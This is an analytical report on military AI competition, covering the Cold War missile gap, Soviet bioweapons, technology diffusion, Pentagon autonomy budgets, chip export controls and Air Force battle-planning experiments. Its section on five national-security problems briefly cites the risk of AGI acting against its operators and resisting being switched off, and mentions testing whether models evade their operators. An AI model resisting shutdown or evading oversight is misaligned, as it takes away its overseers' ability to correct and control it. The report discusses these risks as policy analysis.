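| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

In 1959, CIA analysts accepted Premier Nikita Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was mass-producing long-range missiles, although they had not found a single launch site. They based their estimates partly on what one or two factories could produce. They also took repeated tests of the first Soviet long-range missile as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The best available evidence was misleading, because the missile was too cumbersome and Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better one.

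In September 1961, satellite photographs and other new intelligence led American analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The estimate was still several times too high, but their new forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 was accurate. Air Force intelligence insisted on about 50 launchers, partly because it considered Soviet foreign policy aggressive.

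The American build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. In a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961, still recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles. He acknowledged in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal had it known the Soviets' plans. The intelligence estimates were not solely responsible. A talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the alarm to the surge in Soviet missile and space flights in 1957. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Sputnik did frighten the public before the worst estimates came out.

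AI makes this kind of mistake easier, because satellite photographs can't show what the software in a data centre can do. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists as an open question whether AI will allow major discoveries inside data centres that outsiders can barely observe. A government that can't rule out a rival's breakthrough may build for the worst case, as the United States did.

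### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

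Ken Alibek, a senior official at the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans also had a secret biological weapons programme. He changed his mind only when he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. People who worked on an illegal programme have a motive to make this claim, but the belief was plausible because vaccine and weapons laboratories need much of the same equipment.

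The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for nearly 20 years after the United States had ended its own. Western governments suspected a treaty violation after an anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Defectors later confirmed that the programme existed, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. In a trust dilemma, American restraint would have given the Soviets a reason to stop only if they had believed it was real. A promise to keep human approval for attacks would be similarly hard for rivals to trust if the approval step were a software setting.

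### Being first and spreading widely

These races were about particular weapons, whereas Jeffrey Ding studies how technology changes the balance of power over decades. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, raise productivity mostly by spreading into many other industries. The country that spreads them most widely therefore gains the most, even if another country invented them or leads in the industry that makes them. Ding rejects the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits.

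Ding's best example is the late 19th century, when Germany led in the new chemical industry but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits American manufacturers' wide adoption of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which depended on a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that American businesses adopted computers more widely. His theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and a historian has some freedom in choosing which technologies count. But the Japanese case is a good test, because the rival theory clearly predicted that Japan would overtake the United States.

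Pruet and colleagues agree that general-purpose technologies have often shaped the balance of power more than specific weapons. They also see a possible parallel between AI and early factory electrification. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor, and they gained little until they redesigned the work. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

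The 1991 Gulf War seems to support the view that a lead in weapons can decide a war before the technology spreads to other states. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, and much of it had recent combat experience. The American-led coalition had stealth aircraft, satellite navigation, precision bombs and tanks with sights that worked in darkness and smoke. It won in six weeks, including a 100-hour ground campaign, and lost fewer than 400 soldiers.

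However, the American lead was long-standing and only partly technological. The stealth aircraft had entered service in 1983 and the first navigation satellites had launched in 1978, so American forces had had years to learn to use the new equipment together. Stephen Biddle argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology let the coalition exploit Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and a lack of warning outposts. In computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis did not make these mistakes.

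The two views mostly describe different timescales. Over 30 years, a follower can copy an invention and overtake the inventor by using it better. Iraq had less than six months between invading Kuwait and the first air strikes, which was too little time to copy anything. So a state that fears a war soon has reason to care about what its rival can field now, while a state that wants to remain powerful should care more about its engineers, schools and factories.

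### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Unlike electricity, AI can help to develop better versions of itself, which in Sytsma's growth model is the main way for a lead to widen by itself. AI might also do the engineering work that made earlier technologies slow to spread. The wide pool of skilled people on which Ding's theory depends would matter less if a factory could install AI agents that redesigned its processes without them.

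Faster research does not necessarily make a lead last longer. Suppose two equal countries each speed up their research tenfold, but one does so six months earlier. In those six months, the leader does research that would have taken five years at the old pace, while the follower does half a year's worth, so the leader is 4.5 years ahead at the old pace. Once the follower speeds up too, it can make that much progress in about five and a half months. If both countries then need three years to turn a discovery into working weapons, they field them about six months apart. The head start becomes decisive only if AI also greatly shortens those three years, if the leader's research keeps accelerating, or if the leader uses the six months to stop its rival.

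Pruet and colleagues give the example of submarine detection. If AI makes research on it ten times as fast from 2030, the decade to 2040 would bring a century of progress, while the newest American missile submarines were still entering service. A navy would still have to build the sensors and place them at sea, but submarines take even longer to replace, so slow production would hurt the defender more in this case.

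AI might improve gradually as a country adds resources, or it might improve abruptly. If progress is gradual, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it loses more by fighting than by waiting. If progress is abrupt, attacking early may look better than accepting permanent inferiority. It remains uncertain which will happen. Earlier general-purpose technologies spread over decades, but that doesn't settle the question, because none of them could do research.

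### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Whether the present competition is an arms race depends partly on how much of it is military. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that it was not one, because scholars usually reserve the term for unusually fast growth in military spending, and AI then accounted for about 1 percent or less of the American defence budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so calling the competition an arms race is a bit like calling electrification an arms race. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race altogether.

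Commercial spending suggests that rivalry between states drives AI development less than it drove the naval race before the First World War. Pruet and colleagues report that private AI investment in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, compared with about $140 billion for all Pentagon research, development and testing in 2025. Companies spend this money mainly to win customers, and most would presumably keep spending if China stopped developing AI. After 1908, by contrast, Britain built many of its battleships because Germany was building them.

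Edward Geist of RAND, by contrast, argued in 2016 that it was "already too late to stop the AI arms race" and that governments should manage it instead. Military budgets for autonomy have also grown since Scharre wrote, and officials often justify them by pointing to a rival. The term "arms race" fits drone swarms and the defences against them fairly well, because each side is clearly responding to the other, but it fits chatbots and factory robots poorly.

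The label also affects policy, because a government that thinks it is in an arms race may see safety rules as a handicap. But rejecting the label doesn't remove the danger. Scharre himself warned that armed forces might rush unsafe systems into service or automate decisions to gain speed, and both can happen without a large build-up.

### States that need their people

Earlier races made governments depend more on their people. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studies 13 great powers since 1600 and finds that railways made armies of millions practical because states could move and supply them. In the late 20th century, precision weapons made such armies less useful, and they shrank.

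People who fought in mass armies could ask for something in return. Britain gave the vote to all adult men and many women in 1918, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage find that countries that mobilised heavily for the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. They attribute this to the demand that, in fairness, the rich should pay if the state conscripted the poor to fight.

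Military service did not guarantee rights, however. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union drafted millions of people who had no say in government. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South could not vote freely until 1965. Fear of revolution also helped to extend the vote after 1918, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the war. The evidence suggests that a state's need for soldiers gives people bargaining power, which they can use only if they can organise.

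Taxes may work similarly. A government that depends on taxing its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, while one funded by oil does not. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy across 113 countries. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect, so this evidence is weaker than people often assume.

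Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that states and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and consumers. Voting and law also protect people, but they partly depend on the same need, since a government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient troops. As AI takes over the work, states and economies need people less. This can happen without any machine rebelling, if each government and company simply chooses the cheaper or faster option. Those that hold back lose ground to rivals that don't.

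Suppose a government collects 80 of its 100 units of revenue from wages and the spending they fund. After automation it collects 200 units, 180 of them from AI companies and their data centres. It could then support its people more generously than before, but only for as long as it chose to, because a general strike would reduce its revenue by only a tenth instead of by most of it.

Political institutions can evidently outlast the military need that helped to create them. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and its citizens did not lose the vote. But this is only a partial test, because the country still needed its people as workers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that states could stop needing people as soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once.

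Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but the coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. Horowitz's concern that autocrats could run robotic forces with a few loyalists applies here, because a robotic unit would have attacked unless it had been designed to refuse.

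## National strategies, budgets and security planning

Troops can stop a coup by refusing orders, but governments now plan to do more of their fighting with machines. Their strategies and budgets give some idea of how much. American leaders have put speed ahead of almost everything else, although Congress has not approved most of the money they want. China's leaders have similar ambitions, but outsiders know much less about what they spend.

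### Five problems for planners

Defence planners have to prepare for advanced AI without knowing how capable it will become, or when. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described to a Senate subcommittee five problems AGI could create for American security, based on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to strike back in kind, or it might shift the balance of power more slowly, in favour of the armed forces that adopt it best. It might help people with no expertise make dangerous weapons. It might also act on its own, against its operators' intentions, and resist being switched off. Finally, the pursuit of AGI might cause instability, because states could arm or attack on the basis of what they believe a rival's AI can do.

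Mitre suggests using the list to judge a defence strategy, but a measure against one of these problems can worsen another. A government that fears a sudden decisive weapon might start a secret crash programme to build one first. Katzke and Futerman warned that this could provoke an attack and leave too little time to learn to control the AI. If the government instead fears slow adoption, it might give the best models to every unit, supplier and factory, which would make them easier to steal and misuse.

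Careful testing delays the use of new models. If a thorough test takes four months and a better model comes out every three, a force that uses only tested models is always at least one model behind. Inviting foreign inspectors into the laboratory might reassure a rival, but it might also show the rival what to copy or where to strike.

Some measures help with several problems at once. Guarding a model against theft keeps it from both rival states and terrorists. Testing can reveal both whether a model will help an amateur make a weapon and whether it evades its operators. Efforts to address different problems conflict mostly over speed, secrecy and access, and the United States has openly chosen to move quickly.

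### The American order to accelerate

The Department of War (2026), a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025, set out its approach to AI in a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues the aims its operators intend. In the game where each state chooses to race or hold back, this amounts to a judgment that a disaster would do fairly little harm or that the rival will race anyway. The published text does not estimate either risk, though a classified annex accompanies it.

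The memorandum starts seven projects. One tests new ways of fighting with and against AI, and another develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Three others cover simulation, deterrence and turning intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". The remaining two give commercial models and agents to the department's three million staff. Much of this is decision support and office work rather than autonomous weapons.

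Hegseth's methods for enforcing speed may matter more than the projects. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and he lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Future funding will depend mainly on measures of how much people use each system and how much it helps their mission. Because usage is much easier to measure in peacetime than usefulness in war, units have a reason to use AI whether or not it helps them.

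The National Defense Strategy, which the department published the same month, has four priorities: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden, and rebuilding the defence industry. It treats autonomy only as a means to these ends. Hegseth's orders and the budget show the competition more clearly than the strategy does.

In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). He wants a "high-low mix" of a few sophisticated weapons and many cheap autonomous ones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials aim to have the command working by October 2027 and that its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the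 enemy spend more than the United States does.

The department has named the preparatory project after Agincourt, where the English used longbows to beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent points out that France won the Hundred Years' War.

Creating AUTOWARCOM requires legislation, which Congress may not pass. If it does not, the officials in charge wrote, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes doubts among the leadership of the House Armed Services Committee.

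### What the drone budget would buy

For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the US Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, this was the first time the department had given them their own budget category. Aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion and ground systems for only $210 million. The request spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines, which shows why nobody had a reliable total before (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

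The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The $74.2 billion total includes defences against drones, which the 2026 total leaves out. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives $3.1 billion for those defences in 2026. With them counted in both years, the 2027 total is about four and a half times the 2026 one, compared with more than five times without the adjustment. The department also calls the $53.6 billion a multi-year investment, so the yearly increase would be smaller than either comparison suggests.

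The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down the Drone Dominance request.

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems and encouraging industry to make more | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software and controls that let machines work together | 4.5 | 8% |
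| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.3 | 8% |

Less than a third of the money the department requested would buy machines, and about a twelfth would go to software that lets them operate as a group. Some of the machines will have autonomy built in, but a cheap drone flown by a human pilot also counts towards the total. The request is therefore better evidence that the department wants many drones than that it wants to remove human control.

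The Pentagon's funding plan for drones in 2027 is only a request. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the office in charge, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, received $225.9 million in 2026 and would get $54.6 billion in 2027. Only $1 billion of the 2027 amount is in the ordinary budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority.

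Congress was sceptical of the plan, which House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Senate appropriators offered $6.2 billion for drones and drone defences, including an additional $3 billion for the group. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argued for steady increases rather than "one-time infusions of cash".

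Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion* reports that on 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said the administration no longer saw reconciliation as the path for next year, though it still wanted the full amount. If the Senate's $3 billion is added to the $1 billion in the ordinary budget, the group will get about 7 percent of its request, which is still roughly 18 times what it had the year before.

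The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has said that it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep funding drones if Congress refuses the extra money, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That choice may reveal more about the department's priorities than its request for extra money, which requires little sacrifice. Cancelling a fighter or a ship to fund drones would show that it values the drones more.

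Even approved funding may not produce a working force. The group took over Replicator, a programme that the previous administration announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. DroneXL (2026) reports that Replicator struggled to meet its targets and that test failures became public in 2025. A newer programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. The budget documents don't show whether a drone at that price will work under jamming, or whether units will have trained operators. They also omit classified details, including any description of a $2.4 billion item called "AI-Enabled Deterrence".

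### Rules on autonomous weapons

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, American diplomats described that phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised defences that protect a base or ship from sudden or mass attack need no such review.

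In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), and gives the department 90 days to update the directive. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach.

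Congress may set limits of its own. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June would require a way for people to supervise and stop each autonomous system, records of how it selects targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also wants the defence department to "maximize uses" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

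The bill would write the existing review into law, which would prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it. Under the January memorandum, the board can waive only requirements that are not in statute. Enforcement is less certain, because the bill relies on the department's testing office to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

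### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanised forces depend on engines and armour, "informatized" forces on sensors and networks, and "intelligentized" forces on AI throughout, especially in command. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2022 President Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

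Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that some Chinese military writers expected combat to become too fast for human decisions. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese journal articles by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that others were less confident and worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have little recent combat data for training or checking such systems.

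Procurement records show what armed forces buy. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET searched about 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They estimated that China was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on military AI, about as much as the United States at the time. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership.

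Civil-military fusion seems to bring new Chinese firms into defence work, but the armed forces then rely on private suppliers much as the Pentagon does. This complicates Kahl and Mitre's view that the Chinese state has an advantage because it can direct its companies. Both contract studies cover only contracts that China made public, and the most sensitive ones are probably missing. The spending estimate is therefore a minimum, and the mix of purchases may look more ordinary than it is.

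China's official defence budget covers only broad headings such as personnel and equipment, so it is little help in estimating spending on AI weapons. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, mentions researchers who think China spends about as much as the United States. Nobody outside either government can check this estimate, and the new American budget request may have made it out of date.

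The civilian plans are more specific. In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan aims for diffusion, which Ding's history suggests is the right goal. But its targets share a weakness with Hegseth's usage measures, because a factory can install an AI agent and count toward the targets without producing any more.

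### A parade in Beijing and a factory in Ohio

In September 2025, China showed drones at a military parade in Beijing that were designed to fly autonomously beside fighter jets. Three American officials told Frenkel and colleagues that the Pentagon then concluded its own programme was behind. Officials pressed companies to move faster. In March 2026, the American company Anduril began making similar drones three months early at a factory near Columbus, Ohio. A defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap.

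The United States clearly reacted to China's military parade in September 2025, but the reaction was smaller than it first appears. The US Air Force had already chosen Anduril to develop a combat drone in 2024, and the company had announced its Ohio factory in January 2025, so the parade can at most explain why the work was hurried. An early American drone of this type, the XQ-58, first flew in 2019, and a Chinese state company exhibited one that looked much like it two years later, so each government can describe its own drones as a response to the other's.

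A parade is also poor evidence that a force has been fielded. The drones may have been prototypes, and displaying them didn't show whether their software worked. Soviet boasts similarly misled American analysts in the late 1950s. Anduril benefits when people believe the United States is behind, and so do officials who want larger budgets. They may still be right, but anonymous statements from people with such interests can't establish that the country is behind.

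Russia's plan for autonomous forces failed. In 2014 its military planners wanted 30 percent of its combat power to be autonomous by 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction*, a longer version of the same report. An uncrewed armoured vehicle that Russia tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed targets. The war in Ukraine has advanced Russian drones more than that plan did. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024 and Russia followed in 2025, so the proposed American command has recent precedents.

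Israel's defence ministry set up a directorate for AI and autonomy in January 2025. European governments are rearming, partly because they doubt the American commitment to NATO. The European Union plans a shared network of drone defences by the end of 2027. The AI Act, the Union's main AI safety law, exempts military systems.

### Suppliers that can refuse

Even if machines replace soldiers, the companies that supply the AI could still refuse to take part. A few companies own the most capable models, and Hegseth's 30-day rule makes the Pentagon continuously dependent on them. His memorandum therefore also requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which includes autonomous weapons because American law does not ban them.

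Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using, insisted on assurances that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were too unreliable to run such weapons. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at almost the same time.

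Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which it made under two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

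The government has a reasonable case. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a system during a war. But the court's reasoning applies to every company that updates its own models, including those that accept the department's terms. The 30-day rule increases these companies' exposure because it leaves little time to check whether an update has changed how a model behaves.

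According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the June memorandum extends the policy to other agencies and requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. This weakens companies' power to refuse, one of the few checks that would remain if machines replaced soldiers. A company's refusal has less effect than a mutiny as long as a competitor will take the contract, but it can matter when the customer has no quick substitute. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

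The Pentagon's request includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure, much of it for data centres that the government would own. This would reduce the department's dependence on suppliers' computers but not on their models. Suppliers also help decide what the department needs. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth has asked Elon Musk and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, to co-lead a study of future warfare that will identify gaps in American capabilities. Both men run companies that could sell the department products or services to fill those gaps.

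### Controls on chips and models

Governments also try to keep the technology from their rivals. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Officials justified the rules mainly by saying that China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces. The same chips have civilian uses, so the controls restrict China's whole AI industry.

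American limits on exports of AI chips to China have since wavered. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed weaker versions that stayed just within them, and the government tightened the limits in 2023. In 2025 it blocked one of these weaker chips, the H20, then allowed it again a few months later. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the much more powerful H200 case by case, with a cap on the number that could go to China.

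Denying chips to China makes sense if the main danger is a sudden breakthrough, because even a short delay might then matter. If the main danger is that Chinese companies will learn to do without American suppliers and then win the world market, it makes sense to sell them chips. Denial also signals to China that the United States wants to hold it back, which gives it a reason to build its own chip industry and to expect hostility. Sytsma modelled denial as a defence for the state that is behind, whereas the United States is using it to stay ahead.

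On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

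American controls mostly restrict the hardware needed to build AI, while the Chinese draft restricts the finished technology. A Chinese company could still sell a customer in Brazil access to a restricted model, but it would need permission to run that model in a Brazilian data centre. The rule would let China keep control of the most valuable models without giving up the foreign market. It could also slow the spread of Chinese AI in poorer countries if their governments want to run the models themselves.

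China has more control over materials. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in drone motor magnets, and restricted exports of several in 2025. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, nearly as much as for Drone Dominance, and that money depends on the same reconciliation bill.

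## Experiments comparing people, machines and mixed teams

In its spending plans, the Pentagon assumes that machines can do military work much faster than people without doing it much worse. Experiments can test this by giving people and machines the same task. Software already plans air operations and flies racing drones faster than trained people can. The quality of its plans is less clear, and having a person check them doesn't always help.

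### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas on battle management, the work of directing aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight. It called them DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams had two weeks to build a decision-support tool for one step of the work, and the Air Force compared the results with its staff's unaided work.

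The DASH 1 experiment in April dealt with identifying possible actions against a target. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made this seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people make.

DASH 2 followed in the summer and dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work without help and then built tools to assist them. Staff made three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software made ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times as fast per plan.

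Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the project, said the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that relies on a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be right, because staff make mistakes too. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, so quality seems to depend on details that programmers can easily miss in two weeks.

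Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. Most of this output is useless unless the software can also pick out the few solutions worth reading.

The task in DASH 3, held in September, was to produce whole plans, including supporting aircraft, refuelling and timing. Seven teams built the tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft after an attack on their own base, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), written for the Air Force's public affairs service, reports that people took about 19 minutes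 and the Air Force judged 48 percent of their plans viable, while the software took less than a minute and the best tool's plans were 97 percent viable.

### How much the 97 percent proves

The Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical staff, which favours the software. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each produces viable plans 80 percent of the time, and the judges look at 20 plans from each. By luck alone, the best of the seven would score about 91 percent on average. Luck can't explain a gap as large as 48 to 97 percent, but the same tool could well score lower in its next test.

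The winning company also did a lot of work in advance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and data beforehand, and that this company had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the text into a form its software could use. The time of under a minute leaves out this preparation, which staff would have to repeat whenever the data changed.

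The human participants were at a disadvantage. Most had trained for air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under time pressure. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read. The 48 percent result is therefore a poor estimate of what experienced planners could do on familiar problems. But war also brings unfamiliar problems and tired staff, so the result may be a reasonable guide to how people perform under those conditions.

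The Air Force judged the plans itself, in an experiment meant to advance its own programme. Outside judges who didn't know which plans came from software would have provided stronger evidence, and nothing in Henley's account suggests that the Air Force used any.

The test also left out much of the weather, to which Claude attributed the errors in DASH 2. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Some of the improvement between the two experiments may therefore come from an easier test.

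"Viable" also meant only that a judge thought the plan looked workable. No enemy learned the software's habits and responded by moving its launchers, jamming a radio or setting out decoys. Nor did anyone test whether software can decide if an attack should happen. Generating plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process. If all 13 took equally long, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the whole process by about 7 percent.

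In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for the three steps it had tested separately. An officer quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way but early trends matched the previous results.

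Henley said in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later experiment added rules of engagement that changed during the simulation. Ohlund said that future experiments would use more ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would test judgment better but be harder to score, because experts may disagree about which plan is best.

### Contests of flying skill

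A drone race is easier to judge than a plan for an operation. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that a drone flown by AI won a major race against three former human world champions in October 2026 and set a world record.

People and machines had each won races before that. In 2022, a drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Kumar reports in *AI drone beats human pilot* that a Dutch team's drone beat human pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. According to DroneXL (2026), it carried a single camera, a motion sensor and its own computer, and reached nearly 100 kilometres per hour on an indoor course without outside tracking. Its neural network sent commands straight to the motors, without a separate control system.

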